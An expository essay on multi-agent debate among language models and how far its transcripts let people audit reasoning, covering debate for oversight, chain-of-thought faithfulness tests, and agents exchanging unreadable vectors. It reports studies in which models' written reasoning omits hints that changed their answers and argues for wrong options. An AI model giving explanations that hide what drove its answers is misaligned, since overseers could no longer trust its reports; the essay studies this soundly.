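# Multi-agent debate and the auditability of language-model reasoning

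## What it means to audit a model's reasoning

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own over one or more rounds. The exchange leaves a written record of proposals, calculations, objections and corrections. Researchers first proposed debate for other reasons, but some now value the record because a person can read it line by line to find where the reasoning went wrong. Auditing a model's reasoning means examining such a record to decide what it shows about whether the answer is right and how the model reached it. A record can be good evidence about whether the answer is right but still be poor evidence of how the model reached it.

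### Agents, chains of thought and traces

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one fragment at a time, so it can continue a question with an answer. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a role, a prompt and a turn in an exchange. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), for example, an agent also has tools through which it acts, such as functions it can call or a mouse and keyboard it can operate. Agents in a debate may or may not have tools. They may also all be copies of one model. Three such agents are less independent than they sound, because they learned from the same data and can share the same mistakes.

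Many models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A typical response notes that the third side is missing, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13, and adds the sides to get 30. Everything between the question and the final "30" counts as an intermediate state, a term that covers anything an agent writes along the way, including a hypothesis, a criticism or a cited passage.

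*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates debate with a puzzle that asks for the total number of gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent sets up muddled algebra, guesses that there are 40 rubies, and answers 225. The other correctly finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. Each agent then receives the other's solution and is told to update its response. The first accepts the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 after another exchange. A reader who saw only the final answers would know that the agents agreed, but not that one of them had first given two wrong totals. The full exchange shows both totals and lets the reader find the line that led to each.

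A trace is the stored record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and answers in order. OpenAI's *Trace grading* documentation describes it as an end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. Engineers at Anthropic use the word in much the same way and distinguish the trace from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent's trace may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

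### Two reasons for making models debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate to AI safety research as a way to supervise systems whose answers a person cannot judge unaided, for example because a flaw is too subtle to notice. In the proposed game, two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and only one can win. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to think of the passport, because the agent arguing for Alaska will raise it in order to win. The proposal depends on the claim that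 in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

Their theoretical case is an analogy with complexity theory. One example shows how debate could help an auditor with a claim nobody can check directly, such as how many primes lie below some enormous number. One agent, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, then her count for the lower half or the implied count for the upper half must also be false, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice splits that half and Bob picks again, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The general result concerns a judge limited to checks that take polynomial time. Such a judge can verify a lone agent's answers to problems in the class NP. With perfect play over a polynomial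 number of turns, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach that limit.

Debate leaves an auditor less to read than one might expect. Each debate follows a single line of argument through what could be a vast tree of points and counterpoints, so the record omits, by design, most of what bears on the question. Debate is also mainly a training method. Once the agents have learned to debate, the system can answer without debating, which leaves no debate record to audit.

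Du and colleagues instead use debate to produce a better final answer, with no judge and no winner. Their method needs only the text that each model produces, so anyone can run it on a commercial model through its public interface. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for answer generation, and the difference affects how one should read a transcript. Agents in an oversight debate write to persuade a judge (how well judges handle this is an empirical question), while agents that exchange drafts write for each other and are instructed to take the other solutions into account. Neither arrangement encourages an agent to describe accurately how it reached its own answer.

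### Process transparency and mechanistic interpretability

*Unleashing Diverse Thinking Modes in LLMs through Multi-Agent Collaboration* (He and Feng, 2025) describes DiMo, a system in which agents with different roles propose, criticise and repair an answer. He and Feng restrict "interpretability" to process transparency, by which they mean explicit intermediate states that other agents or people can check. They make no claim about the internal mechanisms of the underlying models, and they complain that debate systems often blur the distinction between process transparency and those mechanisms.

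This distinction is hard to maintain, however. He and Feng also motivate their work with the worry that nobody can tell whether a model reached a correct answer by genuine reasoning or by drawing on something from its training, and they later describe DiMo's written paths as revealing how models reach their conclusions. Checkable steps cannot settle that question, because a model that remembered the answer could write the same steps.

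Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model's weights and activations produce its output. Weights are the numbers set during training, and activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as a set of techniques for explaining a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for work on how a network solves a whole class of problems, rather than why it made one particular decision. Some researchers take the network apart and try to find out what the parts do. Others start from a concept and look for the parts that represent it, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations.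 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

Process transparency, by contrast, is a property of what a system writes down, so a system can have it even if every model inside it is a black box. Conversely, researchers might understand a network's workings thoroughly even if it only outputs an answer. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a structured format for reasoning records, with fields for the claim, the evidence, the tests and whatever is missing, and compares such a record to a flight recorder. A record of reasoning does not make the model more correct, just as a flight recorder does not fly the aircraft. It does give other people something specific to contest, which is probably the fairest description of what process transparency offers.

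### Four questions about a written step

Faced with a single line of a trace, an auditor can ask:

1. Is the step correct?
2. Does its source support it?
3. Did it affect the answer?
4. Does it describe the computation that took place?

An invented sum shows how far apart the answers can be. A bakery's sales sheet lists 48 loaves for Monday and 27 for Tuesday, and somebody asks a model for the total. The model writes that 8 and 7 make 15, so it puts down 5 and carries 1, and that 4, 2 and the carried 1 make 7, which gives 75. The arithmetic is correct and the sheet supports both figures. Now suppose that inside the network no carrying took place. One group of components put the sum somewhere in the seventies. Another had picked up from training that a number ending in 8 plus a number ending in 7 gives a number ending in 5. Together they leave only 75. The written step is the method that children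 learn at school, which turns up all over the text that models learn from, and it is a false account of what this model did. (Barez and colleagues discuss a real case of much the same shape.)

The example so far doesn't show whether the step affected the answer. One could test this by changing the written total to 85 and letting the model continue. If it then gives 85 as its answer, it copied the line above, and if it gives 75, the line made no difference. Either output could come from a network that never carried a digit.

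Researchers discuss much of this as faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break it into four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, they must disclose all the critical causes, and they must be sound, meaning they follow proper standards of reasoning. Soundness fits poorly with the other conditions, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. If the bakery model had actually carried a 2 and written that it did, the step would be faithful even though it was wrong.

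### What it takes to answer them

A competent reader with a copy of the source can judge correctness and support by reading alone. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) builds an audit on that basis. Its auditor is a language model without access to the right answer. It checks whether the conclusion follows from the steps, whether each claim rests on the available evidence, and whether the reasoning addresses alternatives.

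Reading the transcript also helps considerably with error localisation, or failure attribution, which means identifying the step and the agent at which a run went wrong. But reading alone cannot establish the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success, because testing a correction requires a second run. In evidence auditing, an auditor can likewise check whether a cited source exists and supports the claim, but that check does not show whether the agent used the source.

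To find out whether a step affected the answer, someone has to run the model again. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step as its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text up to the step and a is the step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, ends with the answer it originally gave, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once the text includes a. Both are averages over many sampled continuations. If 30 of 50 continuations reach the original answer without the step and 45 of 50 reach it with the step, the advantage is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A value near zero may mean that the step was padding, or that the answer was already fixed before it. This method uses only text that the model itself produces. Editing a step by hand is cruder because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the edited text may be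 unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer may reflect the oddity of the edit.

In a debate, a reasoning step may affect another agent's answer. An auditor can test for this with counterfactual replay, which means changing one step of a stored run and re-running what follows to see whether the outcome changes. Comparing an agent's answers before and after a message is not enough, since the agent may change its answer merely because it gets a second attempt. A reflection control accounts for this with a comparison run in which agents revise for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's messages. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) use this control and argue that a transcript alone cannot establish when a peer changed an agent's decision or what in the message changed it. Debate does have one advantage over a single agent's chain of thought.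 When agents communicate only in text, a complete trace contains every message that could have swayed an agent, though the auditor still cannot be sure what the agent did with those messages.

It is harder still to tell whether a step describes the model's computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between two processes, the movement of information through the model's internal states and its gradual expression in the visible text. The trace contains only the text, which is sometimes enough to refute a description. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates a hypotenuse as 16 and then, without comment, adds 13 to the other two sides, so the written steps cannot be the whole computation. A coherent step does not show whether the description is faithful, and Barez and colleagues hold that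 detecting hidden shortcuts like the bakery model's requires access to the internals. Adding agents does not help, because a second agent that reads "carry 1" can confirm the arithmetic but has no better view of the first agent's activations than a human reader has. Qian makes the related point that neither an agent's declared agreement nor a change in its answer establishes what reasoning produced the answer.

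Inferring a model's reasoning takes care even when its internals are accessible. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present. If disabling a component changes the answer, the component matters, but several explanations of what it does may fit that result.

Researchers also disagree about how much a description has to include. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) treats a written explanation as a compressed version of the underlying reasoning, so an explanation that omits an influence is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Barez and colleagues are stricter. They require a chain of thought to include the causally important operations and how they relate, though not every internal operation. The bakery step fails on both views because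 it reports a carry that never happened. If the model had written only that 48 and 27 make 75, the step would have contained nothing false, but there would have been less to check.

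## How a debate produces steps that can be checked

How much an auditor can check depends largely on the debate's protocol, meaning who writes, what each agent reads before writing, and what the instructions require. If the instructions require only answers, the trace will contain little else.

### Answering alone, then revising

To start a debate on a school maths problem, Du and colleagues prompt each agent to explain its reasoning and finish with a single number. A program then pastes the other agents' responses into a second prompt, and later rounds repeat that prompt with the newest responses. Debate takes a lot of computation, so Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds.

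Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the revision step as a rule:

g(i, t) ~ Lᵢ(q, O(i, t − 1), g(i, t − 1))

g(i, t) is the message that agent i writes in round t, q is the question, and O(i, t − 1) is the set of messages the other agents wrote in the previous round. Lᵢ is agent i's language model with the debate prompt. The symbol ~ means that the model samples its message, so the same inputs can produce a different message on another run. After the last round, the most common answer becomes the debate's final answer.

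No agent sees what the others are writing in the current round, which helps an auditor work out where something came from. Suppose agent 1's second message contains a number. The agent may have taken it from the question, from its own first message or from another agent's first message, or it may have generated the number itself. It can't have taken it from agent 2's second message.

One of Du and colleagues' examples shows how much this helps an auditor. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT at first counts only the remaining 120 GB after the restart and answers 120. Google's chatbot Bard calculates that the whole file takes 100 minutes, but then subtracts 40 GB anyway and also gets the wrong answer. In the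 next round, ChatGPT writes that it is relying on the other agent's calculations, allows 100 minutes for the second download, and answers 160, which neither agent had proposed.

The trace shows exactly which line changed, but the reason is less clear. ChatGPT may have taken the figure of 100 minutes from Bard's message, where it appears as a step that Bard later abandoned, or it may have reread the question and divided 200 by 2 itself.

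The wording of the prompt also affects how readily agents agree. Du and colleagues tried one prompt that asked agents to answer "based off" the others' opinions and another that presented those opinions as additional advice. The second made agents more stubborn, which led to longer debates and better final answers. They found the agents fairly agreeable in general and suggest that training on human feedback may be the reason. A line such as "I agree with the other agent" may therefore reflect the prompt and the training as well as the argument.

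A complete trace must include the agents' earlier drafts and any summaries they read. With many agents, Du and colleagues had a model condense the other responses into one summary before each agent read them. This improved accuracy, but a trace that keeps only the original messages omits the text the agent read. Drafts matter because agents writing biographies of computer scientists tended to drop facts on which they disagreed. The finished biography doesn't show that the disputed claims were ever there, so an auditor looking for signs of uncertainty needs the drafts.

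### An assigned opponent and a judge

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) give two agents opposing sides. An affirmative debater answers the question, and a negative debater, whose prompt tells it to disagree, gives its own reasons and answer. They speak in a fixed order and read the whole debate so far, so the negative debater can respond to what the affirmative debater said in the same round. After each round, a third agent acting as judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution, and if so the debate ends. If the judge hasn't found one after three rounds, it extracts an answer from the full history.

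Liang and colleagues found that once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect rarely produces a new idea, so a debate adds an opponent. In their example, a small circle rolls once around a circle with three times its radius, and the model has to work out how many times the small circle turns. Dividing one circumference by the other gives 3, and the model that reflects on this answer lists reasons why it is right. The negative debater objects that the small circle also makes one turn by travelling around the large one, which gives the correct answer of 4. On 200 questions with similar traps, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26.0% right alone, 27.5% with reflection and 37.0% with debate.

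An objection like this is useful to an auditor because a reader can check the missing turn with two coins. An auditor learns little from the disagreement itself, since the negative debater's prompt requires it, so the evidence is in the content of the objection. More disagreement can also make the output worse. Liang and colleagues found that debaters told to disagree on every point nearly always did, and produced worse translations than debaters given a milder instruction. Translations also got worse when debates were forced to continue after the judge would have stopped them.

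Both protocols let an agent make a step as long or as vague as it likes. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, avoid this by splitting up the task. They use puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Each agent first assigns a role to every player. The agents then discuss one player at a time, and after each discussion an agent may revise its label for that player only. In one puzzle, Olivia claims that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is telling the truth. Both are knights, so her claim is false, and the right label for her is "knave". An auditor can check each agent's label for Olivia before and after the discussion, and knows which judgement the discussion was about. Few real tasks can be divided this way or come with an answer for every part.

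### DiMo's roles and modes

DiMo, He and Feng's system, gets smaller steps by giving each agent a narrower job. He and Feng define a "mode" as a protocol that limits which intermediate states an agent may produce and how other agents may criticise or change them. In the divergent mode, used for commonsense questions, agents produce alternative hypotheses, supporting knowledge and candidate lines of reasoning. In the logical mode, used for maths, they write a stepwise derivation, then check and repair it. All the roles run on the same model with different prompts, and the divergent mode uses a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random.

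| Role | Mode | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Both | The question and, in divergent mode, later the knowledge and reasoning path | An initial answer and, in divergent mode, a refined one |
| Evaluator | Both | The answer | A report on gaps and errors |
| Knowledge Supporter | Divergent | The initial answer and the Evaluator's report | Relevant facts and examples |
| Reasoning Path Provider | Divergent | The Evaluator's report and the supporting knowledge | A line of argument leading to an answer |
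| Refiner | Logical | The answer and the steps that the Evaluator flagged | A solution with those steps rewritten |
| Judger | Logical | A solution that has passed the Evaluator or come from the Refiner | Approval, or a request for another cycle |

In the divergent mode, Q is the question, A the initial answer and E the Evaluator's report on it. He and Feng write the rest as:

A = Generator(Q)

K = KnowledgeSupporter(E, A)

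R = PathProvider(E, K)

O = Generator(R, K)

K is the supporting knowledge, R is the reasoning path and O is the refined answer. The Evaluator, the Knowledge Supporter and the Reasoning Path Provider then discuss O. If all three accept it, the debate ends. Otherwise, they begin another round, up to a preset maximum number of rounds.

In the logical mode, the Evaluator checks the solution step by step. If it finds an error, the solution goes to the Refiner, which rewrites the faulty steps and keeps them consistent with the others. If it finds none, the solution goes to the Judger, which reviews the whole solution and either approves it or returns it for another cycle of evaluation and refinement, again up to a preset limit. In He and Feng's equations, a solution goes to either the Refiner or the Judger, but in their description and worked example, the Judger also reviews the Refiner's changes.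 An auditor would want to know which version the software follows, because if it follows the equations literally, no agent checks those changes.

The modes also differ in where the reasoning comes from. For maths, the Generator is prompted to list the given values with their units, plan the calculation, show all the work and check the result. For commonsense questions, the Generator gives only an answer, and the other agents supply the reasons afterwards. Those reasons can affect the refined answer, but they can't have produced the first one, even when the two answers are the same. He and Feng tried having the Generator reason step by step on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-choice questions. This gave more reasoning to check, but accuracy fell from 80.0% to 75.8%.

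### The jewel problem

He and Feng illustrate the logical mode with a problem they say they picked at random. Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, and Aaron has 5 more than half of Raymond's 973,054. Half of 973,054 is 486,527, but the Generator writes 485,527. It then adds 5 to get 485,532 for Aaron and subtracts 2 to get 485,530 for Siobhan. The addition and subtraction are correct, so both totals are too low by exactly 1,000.

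The Evaluator reports a calculation error in step 1 and recommends recalculating the number of Aaron's jewels. It does not give the right number or identify whether the division or the addition was wrong. The Refiner rewrites the step as 486,527 + 5 = 486,532 and uses the new value to get 486,530. The Judger approves, and 486,530 becomes the final answer.

Readers can check the answer from this trace. Doubling 485,527 gives 971,054 instead of 973,054, so the first division was wrong. Doubling 486,527 gives 973,054, so the correction is right, and the remaining steps follow. The trace also shows that the wrong figure came first, that the Evaluator flagged the step with the error, and that the correct figure appeared only after the flag.

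It proves very little about how the model calculated. Someone halving 973,054 by hand would work from the left and, on reaching the thousands, halve 13 and write 6, but the Generator wrote 5. The network may have worked through the digits in a similar way and made a mistake, or it may have taken a shortcut like the bakery model's, since either could produce the same wrong number.

The repair is just as hard to explain. The Evaluator's report contains no figure, so we can't tell whether it redid the division or flagged the step without having the right value. An Evaluator that flagged the first step of every solution would have written much the same report, and ruling that out would require its reports on correct solutions. The Refiner may have needed the warning to correct the division, or a second try may have been enough. Only a re-run without the warning could distinguish these two explanations.

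### Accuracy and token use

He and Feng tested DiMo on six benchmarks. The results below are for LLaMA-3-8B, the smaller of their two base models. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and GSM-hard is a more difficult version with large numbers. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Method | GSM-hard | GSM8K | Tokens, GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Tokens, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
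| Single model, direct answer | 42.3% | 49.8% | 106 | 76.1% | 95 |
| Single model, chain of thought | 44.7% | 84.0% | 369 | 72.5% | 430 |
| Debate as in Du and colleagues | 34.6% | 75.8% | Not given | 70.6% | Not given |
| Debate as in Liang and colleagues | 15.6% | 43.7% | Not given | 46.2% | Not given |
| DiMo | 71.4% | 90.7% | 1,929 | 80.0% | 19,300 |

DiMo's most impressive result is on GSM-hard, where the smaller model's score rose from 44.7% with chain of thought to 71.4%. With the larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, the gain on GSM-hard is smaller, from 72.4% to 84.1%, and DiMo does worse than the model answering directly on two of the four commonsense benchmarks. The choice of mode also affects the results, and the smaller model's GSM-hard score fell to 57.2% in divergent mode.

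The debate baselines are a weak point. On OpenBookQA, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, Liang-style debate scored 26.4% with the smaller model and 23.4% with the larger one, which scores 93.2% by itself. A fault in the set-up, such as answers in a format that the scoring rejected, seems more likely than debate lowering the larger model's accuracy to chance, but He and Feng offer no explanation. DiMo's lead over this baseline therefore shows very little, and the comparison with chain of thought is more informative.

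In that comparison, He and Feng say they gave every method the same token budget per question, but their own counts show DiMo using 5 times as many tokens as chain of thought on GSM8K and 45 times as many on CommonsenseQA. The budget may have been only an upper limit. They report no counts for the debate baselines, so readers cannot check the claim for those methods. Much of DiMo's advantage could come from extra computation. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that, at equal token budgets, a simple vote among independent answers matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings.

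Elsewhere He and Feng concede that there is a trade-off, but argue that cheap open models make the extra tokens affordable and that an auditable trace is worth having. That is reasonable, but they did not measure how auditable the traces are. They scored only whether the final answer matched the answer key, and left quantitative measures for error localisation and evidence auditing to future work.

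Accuracy is a poor substitute for such measures, as one of their sample GSM-hard problems shows. A farmer with 20 chickens gives them 6,887,483 cups of feed in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and the question is how much they need in the evening. The correct answer, according to the key, is minus 6,887,448 cups. The Generator's prompt includes an instruction to confirm that its answer makes sense, but an agent that followed this instruction and rejected the negative result would be marked wrong.

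### Why debate is expensive

Reading takes up most of the compute in a debate. If each of N agents reads every agent's last message, including its own, the group reads N² messages and writes N in each revision round. Three agents that answer and then revise twice write 9 messages and read 18. Six agents write 18 and read 72.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with isolated self-correction and found that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, almost entirely because of what the agents had to read. In one configuration, the debating agents read 20,432 tokens per problem and wrote 3,384. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models, giving debate and a voting control roughly the same number of tokens to write. Debate still used 2.3 to 4.1 times as many tokens in total.

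Much of this is repetition, because the agents reread the same messages, while an auditor needs to read each one only once. DiMo's 19,300 tokens for a single multiple-choice question may therefore overstate the length of its trace, but He and Feng give only a total and don't separate the tokens the agents read from the tokens they wrote.

### Agents that exchange vectors

If reading and writing text is so expensive, one might ask whether agents need text at all. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, argue that they don't, and that people don't necessarily need to understand the debate in between. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Writing one token throws the rest of that information away. Their method, CIPHER, sends a weighted average instead:

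ē(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) · eᵢ

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability of token i at step t, and eᵢ is that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Suppose a model gives "9" a probability of 55% and "6" a probability of 45%, and the right digit is 6. In a text debate, the other agent will probably receive only the 9, but with CIPHER it receives a blend of the two and can still recover the 6. Across five reasoning tasks and several open models, CIPHER beat text debate by 0.5 to 5.0 percentage points. Two copies of LLaMA2-70B scored 85.0% on arithmetic with CIPHER, up from 81.1% with text debate.

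Pham and colleagues say that CIPHER's messages remain interpretable because a program can replace each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. But this would most likely turn the blend of 9 and 6 into a plain 9, so an auditor would not see what the other agent received. Their experiments suggest that the averages help most where the model is uncertain, which is also where the translation into words is least reliable. Using the averages only where the model was uncertain kept nearly all of the benefit, while using them only where it was confident made accuracy drop sharply.

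Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, go further with LatentMAS, a system whose agents collaborate more than they debate. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. An agent normally turns its last hidden state, the vector that the network's final layer computes, into a token and reads that token back in. In LatentMAS, it feeds the vector back in directly, after a small adjustment that makes it resemble an ordinary input, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. It then passes on its key-value cache, the stored results that each layer consults when it processes new input. The next agent attaches this cache to its own and continues. Only the last agent writes text.

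When the agents worked in sequence, LatentMAS used on average 70.8% fewer output tokens than a text version and was 2.8% more accurate. When specialists reported to a summariser, it used on average 83.7% fewer tokens and was 4.6% more accurate. It also ran about four times as fast. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 95.2% with a 14-billion-parameter model but fell from 89.8% to 88.2% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

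An engineer could still store a complete trace of what the agents passed to each other, but nobody could read it. The number 485,527 doesn't appear on any line, so an Evaluator or a person has nothing to point to.

Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" as a remedy. Each agent produces hidden reasoning and a text response from the same context, but passes only the hidden reasoning to the next agent. They checked 100 GSM8K problems by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and it contained errors in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong. They conclude that the text reliably shows what the agents are doing.

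That conclusion seems too strong. The text comes from the same model working on the same problem, so we would expect it to fail on the same hard problems even if it described the hidden reasoning badly. The test shows that the text helps predict whether the answer is right, but not that an error in the text made the answer wrong. The text cannot have been the cause, because no other agent reads it.

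An auditor can still run experiments on messages that nobody can read. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the hidden message between two agents with one the sender had produced for a different problem, and compared the results with sending no message. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, hidden messages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15.00 points. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points depended on content specific to the problem. On GSM8K, two effects nearly cancelled out. Messages about the wrong problem lowered the same model's accuracy by 6.17 points, and the relevant content raised it by 5.17, for an overall loss of 1.00 point. Zhang and Emu needed controlled replacements to separate these effects, but if the messages had been text, a reader could at least have seen which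 problem each one was about.

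## Whether the written reasons produce the answers

Researchers test whether a written step affected the answer by changing the reasoning or the question and checking whether the answer changes too. In debate, such tests show that the messages an agent reads clearly affect its answer, but that the agent has often settled on that answer before it writes any reasons of its own.

### Cutting, corrupting and hinting

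In the simplest test, a researcher stops a model partway through its chain of thought and makes it answer immediately. If it gives the answer it would have reached anyway, it didn't need the remaining steps. A researcher can also insert an error and let the model continue, as with the altered bakery total. Lanham and colleagues ran tests like these in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Barez and colleagues note that in some cases in that paper, a model reached the right answer despite errors in its steps, much as in the example of the miscalculated hypotenuse.

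Researchers can test whether an explanation omits a cause by adding a hint to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the hint changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted a subtler hint by reordering the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong option.

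The results of all these tests need careful interpretation. A model that answers correctly when given only half of its reasoning may still have needed that half. A model that ignores an inserted error may have redone the calculation without writing it out, so the original step could still have mattered. A model that mentions a hint hasn't necessarily explained how the hint affected its answer.

### Hints and reasoning models

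Developers now train many models to write long chains of thought before they answer. These reasoning models might depend more on what they write and so explain themselves better. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting an answer in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

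Such percentages depend heavily on which cases researchers count. *CRoS* (2026) describes one careful way of scoring. It starts with open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. The score is the share of switches to that wrong answer in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. If a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the chain of thought acknowledges its influence in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%. Dividing by all 100 questions would give 10%, even though the hint may have had no effect on the other 60.

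In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models acknowledged hints in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. These include trials where the hint could have influenced the answer but may not have. When asked afterwards, the models said they had seen the hint in 99.4% of cases. A model can reread the prompt when asked about it, which weakens this as evidence that the models concealed the hints.

The same model can also get very different scores in different tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in *Lie to Me* (2026), almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test, which used different questions, hints and methods of classifying the responses. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount is still dangerous. I think the existence of unmentioned influences matters more to an auditor than any particular rate.

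Reasoning models usually write their thinking separately from the answer that other people or agents see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. A debate trace that stores only the messages agents exchange would omit the words that appear only in the thinking, though such words are not an admission that the hint decided the answer.

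### Easy questions and hard ones

Models rely on their written steps more when a question is difficult for them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In a maths solution they might change a 2 to a 7 or a plus to a minus. In a multiple-choice question they might insert a confident statement that a wrong option was right.

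| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B's normal accuracy | Altered solutions that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

GSM8K was the only benchmark with numerical errors, so the type of error could have explained the difference. To check this, Jia and Mu tried verbal errors on GSM8K, and 6.5% led to a wrong answer. When they tried numerical errors on a harder arithmetic task, 64.5% did. Task difficulty therefore mattered far more than the type of error.

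Jia and Mu conclude that on easy questions the written reasoning has little effect on the answer. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that models follow errors on hard questions. When a model recovered from an inserted error, it might have ignored the altered line or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu had another model classify these cases, and the share it labelled as ignoring the line ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on its instructions. A reasoning-trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was also less likely to follow inserted errors, so a low rate of following them can reflect better checking as well as reasoning that has little effect on the answer.

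In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at points throughout their reasoning and made them answer. A second model read the same partial reasoning and tried to identify which answer, if any, it had reached. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers matched the eventual ones early on, well before the second model could identify them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers started out much less accurate and improved along with the second model's predictions. The difference between the two rates of improvement was 0.505 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.334 and 0.185, so even on hard questions its visible reasoning lagged somewhat behind its forced answers.

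A few steps in a chain of reasoning can have most of the effect on the final answer, and they may look just like the others. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du and colleagues describe two steps from a geometry problem that both read like ordinary self-checking. In the first, the model suspects an error in how it set up the problem, which doesn't change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it suspects an error in the coordinates of one point and finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

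They also found that 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. I don't think that follows, because each estimate comes from letting the model reason to the end. A high value at the first step may only mean that the model can reliably work out the answer. Forcing it to answer without further reasoning is a better test of whether it already has an answer.

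### Answers that come before the reasons

Batra and colleagues applied forced answering to debate. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and in the reflection control each agent saw only its own previous response. For every response in which an agent changed its answer, the researchers reran the model up to the point just before that response and made it choose an option without reasoning. If the choice matched the answer the agent eventually gave, they counted the change as already fixed.

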